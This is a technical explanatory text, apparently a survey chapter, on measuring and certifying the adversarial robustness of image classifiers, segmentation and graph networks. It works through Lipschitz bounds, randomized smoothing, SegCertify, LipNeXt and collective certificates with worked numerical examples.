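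The level of performance can also decide whether a system is worth using. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* counts performance below a minimum as zero, on the grounds that nobody would use such a system. Its example is a handwriting classifier for sorting mail, whose mistakes cost more than it saves in labour once the error rate exceeds 5%. Model A only just meets that standard when nobody attacks it, and model B never meets it, even though B has the smaller drop.

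If 60% and 55% were ordinary attack results instead of exact values, the ranking of A and B would be uncertain too. Both would be upper bounds, so A's true worst-case accuracy might be 50%. Showing that A is better would require proving that its worst-case accuracy is above 55%.

### Errors that an attack repairs

The relative drop matches the success rate only if wrong inputs stay wrong. To see what happens otherwise, let g be the share of initially wrong inputs that become right under the attack. Counting the correct answers afterwards gives

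$$P_a = P_0(1 - \text{ASR}) + (1 - P_0)\,g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{relative drop} = \text{ASR} - \frac{1-P_0}{P_0}\,g$$

Zimmerli and colleagues measured the size of this effect. They wanted success rates for 36 image classifiers, but some of their test sets contained only altered images. For those sets, they took the clean accuracy from a similar collection of images and used the relative drop in accuracy as a substitute. They checked this substitute against the true success rate on 19 attacks for which they had both versions of each image. Over the 684 combinations of model and attack, the relative drop was too low by 3.09 percentage points on average. For a model with a clean accuracy of 80%, an error of that size means about 12% of the initially misclassified images were classified correctly after the attack.

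The study's attacks include random perturbations and geometric masks drawn over a photograph, with no limit on the size of the change and no access to the model's gradients. These changes can easily turn a wrong answer into a right one by accident. The study therefore tests the assumption, but its success rates are not evidence about h_ε at a stated budget.

The assumption holds by definition for the worst case, since the adversary may leave an input unchanged. So evaluators can tighten their bound by counting an input as correct only if the model was right both before and after the attack. Suppose an ordinary attack had corrected 5% of model B's initial errors. Those inputs would make up 1.9 of the 55 points, so the tighter upper bound on robust accuracy would be 53.1%. The success rate would be 14.4%, although the relative drop would still be 11.3%. For a metric with more than two values,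 such as pixel accuracy, the evaluator can take the lower of the clean and attacked scores for each image.

### What a drop is good for

Djilani and colleagues chose a success rate over robust accuracy. They argue that robust accuracy reflects a model's initial performance as much as its intrinsic robustness, so it is a poor basis for comparing models with different clean accuracies.

This is a good argument when the aim is to find out what is wrong with a model. Model B loses 38 points to ordinary errors and 7 to the adversary, so its developers should first improve its clean accuracy. Model A loses 5 points to ordinary errors and 35 to the adversary, so it needs work on robustness. Readers can't see this difference from the worst-case accuracies of 60% and 55% alone, but if a paper also reports clean accuracy, they can calculate every drop. They can't recover either accuracy from a success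 rate alone.

A success rate also depends partly on clean accuracy, because each model's rate is calculated on a different set of images, the ones it classifies correctly. Suppose that out of every 100 images, A correctly classifies the 62 that B does, plus 33 harder ones that B misses, and that under attack A stays correct on 58 of the shared images and only 2 of the harder ones, for its total of 60. The adversary then succeeds on 4 of the 62 shared images against A (6.5%) and on 7 against B (11.3%). A is less sensitive on the images both models classify correctly, although the adversary's overall success rate is more than three times as high against A as against B. Researchers who want to compare sensitivity should therefore also report results on the shared images.

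The relative failure objectives of Massena and colleagues define sensitivity in terms of the worst case. If failure means losing half of the original pixel accuracy, an image that starts at 0.95 fails at 0.475, and one that starts at 0.62 fails at 0.31. Stability is also a worst-case measure of sensitivity. The accuracies above imply a stable share between 60% and 65% for A, and between 55% and 93% for B, so B may well be the more stable model. Unlike a reported drop, both measures cover every change in the ball, not just those that one attack tried.

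### What a report has to state

A reader can use a figure from an attack as evidence about h_ε if they can tell which minimum it bounds and how thoroughly the attacker searched. The HICAT result on CIFAR-10 is an example.

| Item | HICAT result | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | accuracy | a rise in loss cannot be converted into a loss of accuracy |
| Allowed changes | ℓ∞ perturbations | the same ε means a different ball in another norm |
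| Budget | 8/255 | a larger budget can only lower the worst case |
| Attack and effort | AutoAttack, with four components | a weak search leaves the bound too high |
| Clean value | 85.92% | readers need it to convert a drop into a level |
| Denominator | all test images | conditional accuracy would be 63.5% |
| Combination of attacks | worst result for each image | the lowest average of any single attack can be higher |

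A report must describe the allowed changes precisely enough for readers to reconstruct the ball. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, for instance, measure distortion by the mean squared error per input value. An error of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of 0.35 for a 64 × 64 pixel colour image, but 2.19 for a 400 × 400 one. They also fix the success rate at 90% and report the distortion needed to reach it, which reverses the usual practice. This suits an attack without a fixed budget, for which Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting distortion instead of a success rate.

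The denominator should also include inputs that have no ordinary result. *DecisionRobust* excludes invalid attack responses, and some defences refuse to classify suspicious inputs. If an evaluator leaves out refusals, a model can appear more robust by refusing more often. Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve showing how the refusal threshold affects clean accuracy.

Effort is the hardest item to judge from a description, so Carlini and colleagues suggest checks on the results themselves, though they warn that passing these checks does not prove an evaluation sound. Doubling the number of steps should not raise the attack's success rate, but increasing the budget should. At very large budgets, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the adversary turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model must then give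 every image the same label, so its worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, cannot exceed 10%. If an attack leaves accuracy at 30% with that budget, the search has failed, and its results at 8/255 deserve little trust.

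## Guaranteed lower bounds for larger networks

A certificate is a proved lower bound on worst-case performance, so it also holds against attacks not yet invented. Exact verifiers can provide one, but they time out on most large networks. Two other methods need less computation but are not exact. Lipschitz certificates bound how far a network's outputs can move when its input changes, while randomized smoothing adds noise to the input many times and takes the most common prediction. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes these two families as the current leaders for ℓ2 perturbations.

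### A safe radius from the margin

A function f is L-Lipschitz in ℓ2 if its outputs never move more than L times as far as its inputs:

$$\|f(X_1)-f(X_2)\|_2 \le L\,\|X_1-X_2\|_2 \quad \text{for all } X_1, X_2$$

Suppose a classifier has L = 1 and returns the logits 2, 1 and −1 for cat, dog and truck. To change its decision, an adversary has to close the gap of 1 between cat and dog. The smallest output change that does so lowers the cat logit by 0.5 and raises the dog logit by 0.5. Its size is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, so the input has to move at least 0.71 as well. For a margin M between the two largest logits, the same argument gives a lower bound on the robustness radius of a correctly classified input:

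$$R \ge \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

In ℓ∞ the divisor is 2L, with L measured in that norm. For a two-class model that returns one signed score, the radius is at least the absolute value of that score divided by L, with no extra factor. For the linear classifier with a margin of 1.2 and weights of ℓ2 norm 2.291, this bound is 0.524, which is the exact radius.

The margin certifies that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the certificate covers the whole budget. This share is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

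It is hard to find a small valid L. Multiplying the constants of all the layers always gives a valid one, where a linear layer's constant is the most it can stretch any vector and a ReLU's is 1. But this product is larger than necessary unless a single input change can get the maximum stretch from every layer, which is rarely possible. In the two-unit network used earlier to explain exact verification, the first and last layers each have a constant of √2, so the product is 2, although the slope of the margin never exceeds 1. At the original input, where the margin is 0.5, the product certifies a radius of 0.25, half the true radius. Such losses compound over dozens of layers.

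A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant L is known. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at the image itself, but its decision boundary is only about 0.07 away. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

### Networks with a small constant by design

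Designers usually fix the Lipschitz constant at 1 before training. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so a stack of orthogonal layers and suitable activations is 1-Lipschitz, and the product of the layers' constants is a much tighter bound. Training has to keep the weights orthogonal, or close to it. A penalty in the loss can encourage this but doesn't guarantee it. Other methods compute every weight matrix from free parameters with a formula that always yields a valid matrix, or use an optimizer that only moves along the set of orthogonal matrices. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

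The constraint reduces accuracy. Massena and colleagues trained the segmentation architecture DeepLabV3 with and without it on Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes. When trained for accuracy, the Lipschitz network reached a pixel accuracy of 92.07% and an mIoU of 51.80, against 94.41% and 64.55 for the unconstrained one. Its margins were still too small to certify anything useful at non-trivial budgets. The certified figures below therefore come from different networks, trained with a loss that favours larger margins at some cost in clean accuracy.

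### From a ball of inputs to a ball of outputs

A segmentation network makes a decision for every pixel, and the adversary has a single budget for all of them. Massena and colleagues handle this by replacing the adversary's real problem, which is to choose an input, with an easier one in which the adversary edits the outputs directly:

$$h_\epsilon(X,Y) \;\ge\; \min_{\|\alpha\|_p \le L\epsilon} h\big(f(X)+\alpha,\, Y\big)$$

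The proof is short. Take any allowed input X̃ and let α = f(X̃) − f(X) be the resulting change in the outputs. By the Lipschitz property,

$$\|\alpha\|_p \le L\,\|\tilde X - X\|_p \le L\epsilon$$

Allowed inputs can therefore produce only outputs in the ball of radius Lε around f(X). The right-hand minimum is taken over that entire ball, and enlarging the set cannot raise the minimum.

The bound is pessimistic because the output ball also contains outputs that no input produces. Suppose a network has one input x and two pixels, each correct while its score is positive. The scores are

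$$A = 0.3 + x/\sqrt{2}, \qquad B = 0.3 - x/\sqrt{2}$$

This network has L = 1, the original input is x = 0, and the budget is 0.43. An adversary who edits the outputs directly can push both scores to zero with a change of size 0.3√2, or about 0.424, so the bound guarantees only an accuracy of 0. But in the network, lowering one score raises the other, so no input makes both pixels wrong, and the true worst-case accuracy is 50%.

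Real segmentation networks leave much more room for such impossible outputs. A 1,024 × 1,024 Cityscapes image has about 3.1 million input values, but the network returns 19.9 million logits, one per pixel for each of the 19 classes used in evaluation, so the logits cannot all vary independently. Massena and colleagues accept the loss because the output problem is so easy to solve.

### One budget for all pixels

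Let R_ω be the certified radius of pixel ω, computed from its own margin and set to 0 if the pixel is already wrong. Making that pixel wrong takes an output change of size at least L·R_ω. Changes to different pixels affect different logits, so in ℓ2 their squared sizes add up. Dividing by L² leaves a simple condition for any set of pixels that could be wrong together:

$$\sum_{\omega \,\text{wrong}} R_\omega^2 \le \epsilon^2$$

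Finding the largest such set is a knapsack problem, which means choosing items to maximize their total value without exceeding a weight limit. Every pixel has the same value here, so one can solve it by adding pixels in order of increasing radius until the next one would exceed the budget.

In this example, ten pixels have radii 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the budget is 0.5, so the squared budget is 0.25.

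| Pixels made wrong | Radius of the last one | Its squared cost | Total cost | Within 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | yes |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | yes |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.14 | yes |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.30 | no |

At most four pixels can be wrong, so the certified pixel accuracy is 60%. Certifying each pixel separately would guarantee only 50%, because five of the radii are at most 0.5. The adversary can cause any one of those five errors within its budget, but not all five at once.

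With many pixels, the difference can be enormous. If each of 1,048,576 pixels had a radius of 0.01, a budget of 0.1 would exceed every radius, so judging each pixel separately would certify nothing. Accounting for the shared budget limits the attack to 0.1² / 0.01² = 100 errors. This advantage depends on the norm. In ℓ∞, the size of a combined output change is its largest entry, so attacking a second pixel uses no extra budget and both methods give the same answer.

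The same procedure works for the false negative rate if it runs only over the pixels that truly belong to the polyp. It also works for stability, where pixels that are already misclassified keep the radius computed from their margin instead of getting 0.

### Intersection over union

An adversary can lower a class's IoU by making the model miss pixels of the class, which shrinks the numerator, or by making it assign the class to other pixels, which enlarges the denominator. Because these errors affect IoU differently, sorting all pixels in one list no longer works. Massena and colleagues try every way of splitting the budget between the two kinds of error and, within each part, start with the pixels that use the least budget.

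For example, suppose a model finds all four pixels of a class with no false alarms, so its IoU for that class is 1. Making the model miss one pixel requires a squared budget of 0.04, and a second miss requires another 0.09. The three easiest false alarms require 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. With a squared budget of 0.05, the adversary can cause one miss (IoU 3/4), two false alarms (4/6), or one of each (3/5). The last option gives the lowest IoU, so the certified IoU is 0.60.

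### The budget needed for a given loss

The reverse question asks how large a budget must be to push pixel accuracy below a threshold γ. The sorted list answers this too. Add up the smallest squared radii until there are enough wrong pixels, then take the square root. The accuracy falls below γ only when more than (1 − γ)|S| of the |S| pixels are wrong, so the required number is

$$n = \lfloor (1-\gamma)\,|S| \rfloor + 1$$

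The formula printed by Massena and colleagues has ⌈γ|S|⌉ instead, which uses the share of correct pixels in place of the share of wrong ones. In the ten-pixel example with γ = 0.9, accuracy falls below the threshold at two errors. One pixel is already wrong and a second error requires 0.1, so the certified budget is 0.1. The printed formula counts nine errors and gives 1.61, sixteen times the correct value. For low thresholds, the printed formula gives too small a budget. With γ = 0.3, it gives 0.22 and the correct count gives 1.34, so the printed result is valid but weak.

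For the false negative rate, γ already refers to a share of missed pixels, so their count is right except at exact ties. Their published results for the reverse question concern this rate, so the slip does not affect those results.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any network, including one whose Lipschitz constant is unknown. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the standard procedure for a classifier:

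1. Make some noisy copies of the input by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. Classify them, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify n fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first copies would bias the count in its favour.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit p on the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the candidate's label. The chance that this limit is too high is at most α, the failure probability.
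4. If p is above one half, return the candidate with the certified ℓ2 radius below. Otherwise abstain, which means giving no answer.

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.28 for p = 0.9, so a 90% vote at σ = 0.25 gives a certified radius of 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

Brau and colleagues explain that the formula is itself a Lipschitz certificate. Moving the input shifts the distribution of its noisy copies, but the old and new distributions overlap heavily if the move is small compared with σ, so the vote share cannot change abruptly. For any network, Φ⁻¹ of the candidate's true vote share is (1/σ)-Lipschitz. The candidate keeps its majority until this value reaches zero, which takes a move of at least σΦ⁻¹(p). For the linear example with a radius of 0.524, noise of σ = 0.25 leaves the label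 unchanged on about 98.2% of copies, and the formula again gives 0.524.

Large radii require many samples. With σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, a unanimous vote of 100 copies gives a lower limit of 0.933 and a radius of 0.38. A unanimous vote of 10,000 copies gives a radius of 0.80, and a million copies only raise the radius to about 1.09.

The certificate covers only the smoothed model, whose prediction is the network's most common output over many noisy copies of the input. A hospital that ran the underlying network once per image would have no guarantee. In the definition of h_ε, f therefore has to be the smoothed model. Each prediction then takes many passes through the network, and the noise can lower accuracy by hiding detail.

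Each certificate also has a small chance of being false. With α = 0.001, a test on 10,000 images could include ten false certificates on average. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, consider even this rate unsuitable for security-critical uses that need absolute guarantees. They add that smoothing takes so much computation that most evaluations have used 1,000 images or fewer.

### A million votes at once

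Smoothing is harder to apply to segmentation. If each complete label map counts as one class, almost every noisy copy produces a slightly different map, so no map gets a majority. If each pixel gets its own certificate and the image takes the smallest radius, one unstable pixel makes the radius small for the whole image. The chance of error also grows with the number of pixels. At α = 0.001 per pixel, about 1,000 of a million certificates could be false.

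Fischer and colleagues' method, SegCertify, abstains on unstable pixels. It sets a threshold τ of at least one half and returns a label only if there is enough evidence that the pixel's top class has a probability above τ. All labelled pixels share the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. To limit false certificates, the method applies the Holm correction, a standard rule for multiple tests. The pixel with the strongest evidence must pass at level α/N, where N is the number of pixels, the next at α/(N − 1), and so on until one fails. With probability at least 1 − α, every label SegCertify returns is then stable within the radius.

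Fischer and colleagues tested it on 100 Cityscapes images. With the images reduced to half their width and height before segmentation, the smoothed model had a certified pixel accuracy of 88% at a radius of 0.17 and abstained on 6% of pixels. The underlying network, which was trained with noise, had an accuracy of 89% without smoothing, compared with 96% for an ordinary network. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from making the network tolerate noise rather than from certification. Each image took about 76 seconds.

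### Certified accuracy on street scenes

Massena and colleagues compared their method with SegCertify on Cityscapes. They ran their Lipschitz network on the whole test set. They ran SegCertify on an unconstrained network trained with noise, and only on 100 images because of the computation it requires. They tried six noise levels, kept the best for each setting and repeated each run five times. Abstentions counted as errors.

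| ℓ2 budget | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Passes per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 81.80% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, σ = 0.3 | 53.48% | 60 | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 83.13% | 80 | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 77.34% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.4 | 38.91% | 60 | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 84.84% | 120 | 63.3 s |

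The Lipschitz certificate is about 600 times as fast as SegCertify, and its certified accuracy at the smaller budget of 0.1 is only 1.3 points lower. SegCertify's certified accuracy rises from 83.13% at 0.1 to 84.84% at 0.17 because it used more passes at the larger budget; true worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget. A guarantee at 0.17 also holds at 0.1, so 120 passes would certify about 85% at the smaller budget too, putting the Lipschitz network about three points behind.

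The correction for a million pixels also explains the poor results with 60 passes. At a budget of 0.17 and σ = 0.2, a pixel needs 95 votes to pass the first Holm test, even if all the votes agree. With only 60 votes, SegCertify could certify nothing at that noise level. Certification therefore required more noise, which made the network less accurate.

The two methods ran on different networks, so the table cannot show which certificate is tighter. Massena and colleagues applied both, with a budget of 0.1, to one Lipschitz network trained on 128 × 128 pixel photographs of pets. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 samples to beat the Lipschitz bound, which made it about 2,000 times slower. This suggests that SegCertify led on Cityscapes, where it used 80 to 120 passes, because its underlying network was more accurate.

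The budgets are small for images of this size. If colour values must be whole steps of 1/255, an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 is enough to change 650 of the 3.1 million values by one step each.

Even so, the guarantee for a rare class almost vanishes. For the "person" class on Cityscapes, Massena and colleagues certify these values of the IoU, in percent:

| ℓ2 budget | 0 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
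|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified IoU | 47.37 | 31.76 | 21.15 | 11.43 | 6.49 | 3.83 |

People cover few pixels, so an adversary who uses the whole budget on them can do much more damage to this score than to overall pixel accuracy. The true worst case at 0.1 lies between 3.83 and 47.37. The certificate is too low to show whether an attack could make the network miss the people in the scene.

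### Two averages for polyps

For polyp detection, Massena and colleagues used Kvasir-SEG, a collection of endoscopic images, which they resized to 256 × 256 pixels. A forward pass took about 0.05 seconds, fast enough to assist a surgeon during a procedure. They answered both questions about the false negative rate (FNR) and averaged the answers over the test images.

| ℓ2 budget | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
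|---|---|---|---|
| Mean certified limit on the FNR | 0.612 | 0.768 | 0.871 |

For the reverse question, the averages are:

| FNR to reach | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean certified budget required | 0.423 | 0.563 | 0.675 |

For a single image, the answers in the two tables would be inverses, but this relation does not hold after averaging. This is why the tables seem to contradict each other. With a budget of 0.2 the rate could be as high as 0.768, yet reaching 0.70 is listed as taking a budget of 0.423.

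Suppose image A reaches an FNR of 1 at a budget of 0.05, while image B stays at 0.4 until the budget reaches 0.8 and then rises to 1. The mean FNR is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.70 from a budget of 0.05 until 0.8, because only image A has failed. The mean budget required for each image to reach an FNR of 0.70 is (0.05 + 0.8)/2 = 0.425. Averaging the FNR at a fixed budget describes the damage when every image is attacked with the same budget, while averaging the required budgets lets a robust image offset a fragile one.

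The images seem to differ widely. In one example, which Massena and colleagues ran on a smaller network, the FNR was 0.01 without an attack and provably no higher than 0.14 at a budget of 0.25. Neither average is a guarantee for any particular patient, so a surgeon should rely on the certificate for that patient's image.

### The gap between certificates and attacks

To see how loose the bounds might be, Massena and colleagues attacked 500 pet images with three methods designed or adapted for segmentation (ALMA, ASMA and PDPGD). They took the lowest pixel accuracy for each image and compared the results with the guaranteed bounds at several budgets. The gap between them grew as the budget increased.

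Part of the gap between the bounds comes from the certificate. A larger output ball contains more impossible outputs, such as the one with both pixels wrong in the two-pixel example. Massena and colleagues add that certifying larger budgets well takes a more robust and less accurate network than the one they tested. The rest of the gap comes from the attacks, which may have missed worse inputs. Massena and colleagues describe their networks as very robust based on these results, but an upper bound alone cannot support that.

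Nobody knows how much each cause contributes. For the digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues solved exactly, the certificate was always further from the exact value than the attack was, but those networks were small and the certificates were of a different kind.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

LipNeXt, the architecture of Hu and colleagues, is a 1-Lipschitz network that avoids compute-heavy convolutions. Each layer shifts some of its features to neighbouring positions and mixes them with orthogonal matrices, which the optimizer updates directly. This design makes much larger networks practical. The next table compares its best CIFAR-10 version with BRONet, a Lipschitz network from 2025. Both used extra training images from a diffusion model. All values are in percent.

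| Network | Parameters | Clean | ℓ2 36/255 | ℓ2 72/255 | ℓ2 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Clean accuracy improved by 5.5 points, but certified accuracy at the two larger budgets improved by only 1.2 and 1.3 points, although LipNeXt has more than seven times as many parameters. Adding the generated images also helped Hu and colleagues raise the certified accuracy of a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters from 73.2% to 79.2% at 36/255.

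On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a budget of 36/255 and a clean accuracy of 57.0%, compared with 40.7% and 52.3% for BRONet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for a budget of 1, which is common in work on smoothing. It has a certified accuracy of 22.4% and a clean accuracy of 41.0%, compared with 14.2% and 18.8% for an earlier Lipschitz network.

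Hu and colleagues call these results the state of the art, but their tables contain only Lipschitz networks, so other methods may achieve higher certified accuracy. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) provides a baseline for smoothing, though not a record. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing of a ResNet-110, with σ = 0.25, 10,000 samples and α = 0.001, certified 39.17% of CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, and 23.95% of CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of the same kind. That radius is larger than 108/255, or 0.42, so these figures don't show which method is better.

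A higher percentage may also come from an easier test. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84.3% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, but the ℓ1 ball is much smaller than the ℓ2 ball of the same radius. The method also passes the noise through a locally linearized version of the network, so its result is a certificate for the real network only if it accounts for the linearization error.

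Comparing certificates with attacks requires the same norm and budget, and ideally the same network. LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 81.7% is higher than the 73.71% left by attacks on the leading RobustBench network, even though certificates give lower bounds and attacks give upper bounds. These results are consistent because the attack budget was 8/255 in ℓ∞, which allows changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 1.74, about twelve times LipNeXt's 36/255. An ℓ2 certificate implies only a weak ℓ∞ certificate. For example, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR image covers an ℓ∞ budget of only 2.3/255.

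Hu and colleagues do not report attacks on their networks, so the only upper bound they provide on robust accuracy is clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's robust accuracy is therefore between 81.7% and 92.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, and between 55.8% and 92.7% at 108/255. Attacks within the same radii could narrow these ranges considerably by lowering the upper bounds.

### When a certificate is wrong

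A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it is inaccurate. Many programs estimate a layer's constant with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. If the estimate is 1.0 and the true constant is 1.2, every certified radius is 20% too large. Methods that approach the constant from above avoid this error. Brau and colleagues also describe flaws that Tobler and colleagues found in the reference code of GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a budget of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that budget.

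Rounding affects Lipschitz certificates as well as exact verifiers. LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic during training, so Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its constant depends on the whole computation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program that computes in exact arithmetic. An adversary who controls the weights can make this program issue false certificates for ordinary test images at standard budgets. To fix this, Murray keeps the exact network's Lipschitz constant and adds a separate bound on how much rounding can change the outputs for any input in the ball.

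## Metrics that combine many predictions

A test result usually combines thousands of predictions into one number, but most attacks and certificates work on one input at a time. Their results are easy to combine if the adversary can change every input independently and the metric is an average. Combining them is harder when several predictions depend on the same altered input, or when the damage depends on which error the model makes.

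### Averages and F1 scores

Suppose a test set has N inputs and the adversary chooses a separate change for each. If the metric is the average score, its minimum is the average of the minima:

$$\min_{\tilde X_1,\dots,\tilde X_N}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} h\big(f(\tilde X_i),Y_i\big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} h_\epsilon(X_i,Y_i)$$

No score can fall below its minimum, so the left side is at least as large as the right. The adversary chooses the change to each input independently, so it can give every input its worst change at once, which makes the two sides equal. The same proof works for a weighted average if the attack cannot alter the weights. It therefore covers pixel accuracy over images of different sizes, where each image is weighted by its number of pixels.

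F1, a common metric for rare classes, is not an average over inputs. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of positives that the model finds). With TP for the positives found, FP for the false alarms and n₊ for all positives,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{TP + FP + n_+}$$

The correct answers are fixed, so an attack cannot change n₊. F1 falls when TP falls, and when FP rises it falls or stays at 0. How much an error lowers F1 depends on the other predictions, but no error raises it. With two classes, each input can also be misclassified in only one way, so F1 is lowest when the adversary causes every error it can.

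A spam filter that catches 8 of 10 spam messages and flags 4 legitimate ones has an F1 of 16/22, or 0.73. If an adversary can hide 3 of the caught messages and get 5 more legitimate ones flagged, hiding the spam alone lowers F1 to 0.53, the false alarms alone lower it to 0.59, and both together lower it to 0.42. An evaluator can get an upper bound on the worst-case F1 by counting the inputs where an attack succeeded as wrong, and a lower bound by counting every input without a certificate as wrong.

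### Predictions that share one altered input

An adversary cannot make these choices independently for each pixel of an image. If it can flip the prediction for either of two pixels but not both at once, counting pixel by pixel gives 0 of 2 correct, while the true minimum is 1 of 2. This happens in the two-pixel network used earlier to explain Lipschitz certificates, because lowering one pixel's score raises the other's.

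In general, for the pixels or other outputs n of one input,

$$\min_{\tilde X}\sum_n \mathbb{1}[\text{output } n \text{ is right}] \;\ge\; \sum_n \min_{\tilde X} \mathbb{1}[\text{output } n \text{ is right}]$$

The right side lets the adversary use a different altered image against every pixel. It is still a lower bound, so adding up separate certificates gives a valid but pessimistic result. Adding up separate attacks can give a figure below the true minimum, for example by counting pixels A and B as both wrong when a different altered image caused each error. To get a valid upper bound from attacks, an evaluator has to score each altered image as a whole.

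### Collective certificates

A collective certificate bounds how many predictions hold simultaneously when they all share the same perturbed input. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first published in 2021) proposed the first one. It deals mainly with graph neural networks, which label every node in a graph, such as each paper in a citation network. Each node has a list of yes/no attributes, and the adversary may change at most r attributes across the whole graph.

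A network with two layers classifies a node from the nodes at most two links away, which form its receptive field. Changes elsewhere cannot affect that prediction. The certificate starts from an ordinary one for each node, which gives the smallest number of changes p_n at which the guarantee for node n ends. It then looks for the most damaging way to distribute the budget:

$$\min_{b}\;\#\Big\{n : \sum_{m \in \text{field}(n)} b_m < p_n\Big\} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_m b_m \le r$$

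Here b_m is the number of changes at node m, and # counts the nodes that keep their guarantee. Suppose three nodes have separate receptive fields, 4 changes within a node's field void its guarantee, and the budget is 5. Evaluated separately, none of the three predictions is guaranteed at this budget. But voiding two guarantees would take 8 changes, so at least two predictions hold. If all three fields overlapped at one node, 4 changes there could void every guarantee, and the combined certificate would guarantee no more than the separate ones.

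This is an integer program, which becomes slow to solve on large graphs. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore solve its linear relaxation, which still gives a valid lower bound. On Citeseer, a citation graph with 2,110 nodes, the calculation took 0.29 seconds and raised the average certifiable radius for deleted attributes from 7.18 to 351.73 without any change to the network.

The size of that jump owes something to the way they average. They weight each budget by the share of nodes certified at it, so a long stretch of large budgets with few certified nodes can raise the average a great deal. A plainer comparison comes from another citation graph, Cora-ML, where separate certificates guarantee half of the predictions against at most 6 deleted attributes and the collective one against 39. (These guarantees concern stability, not correctness.)

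The gain depends entirely on locality, so the collective certificate is no better than a separate count if every prediction uses the whole graph. The same is true if the adversary is allowed to add links, since a new link can bring any node into any receptive field.

Most segmentation networks have no strict receptive fields, but nearby pixels usually affect a prediction more than distant ones. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger et al., 2022) uses this weaker property. It first shows that ordinary certified radii are not enough, because if two pixels are each known only to be safe up to a radius of 0.1, a single change of size 0.11 might break both. The certificate therefore has to record where in the image a change does harm.

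Their method divides the image into a grid and smooths each cell's predictions with a separate noise pattern, weak in the cell itself and stronger further away. For an ℓ2 budget, the guarantee for output n then holds as long as

$$\sum_d \frac{\delta_d^2}{(s_d^{(n)})^2} < \big(\Phi^{-1}(q_n)\big)^2$$

where δ_d is the change to input value d, s_d^(n) is the noise level there when the model predicts output n, and q_n is the vote share of the winning class. Changes in places with strong noise count for less.

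For example, one pixel in the left half of an image and one in the right half might each have a vote share of 0.9, with noise of 0.1 in the pixel's own half and 0.4 in the other. A change of 0.128 in a pixel's own half is enough to end its guarantee, but a change confined to the other half must reach 0.51. Ending both guarantees takes a combined change of at least 0.176. At a budget of 0.15, counting the pixels separately therefore certifies neither, while the collective certificate guarantees that at least one prediction holds.

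On 100 photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard segmentation dataset, this raised the largest certifiable budget for one smoothed network from 0.45 to 1.15. In another comparison, localized smoothing had an mIoU 6.1 points higher than ordinary smoothing and a slightly larger average certified radius (0.25 against 0.24). But a grid of 15 cells needs 15 sets of noisy images, which came to 153,600 images per photograph in this experiment. When ordinary smoothing could use as many, it usually did better, except for some of the most accurate networks. Massena and colleagues cite a running time of 1,204 seconds per image for localized smoothing on Cityscapes.

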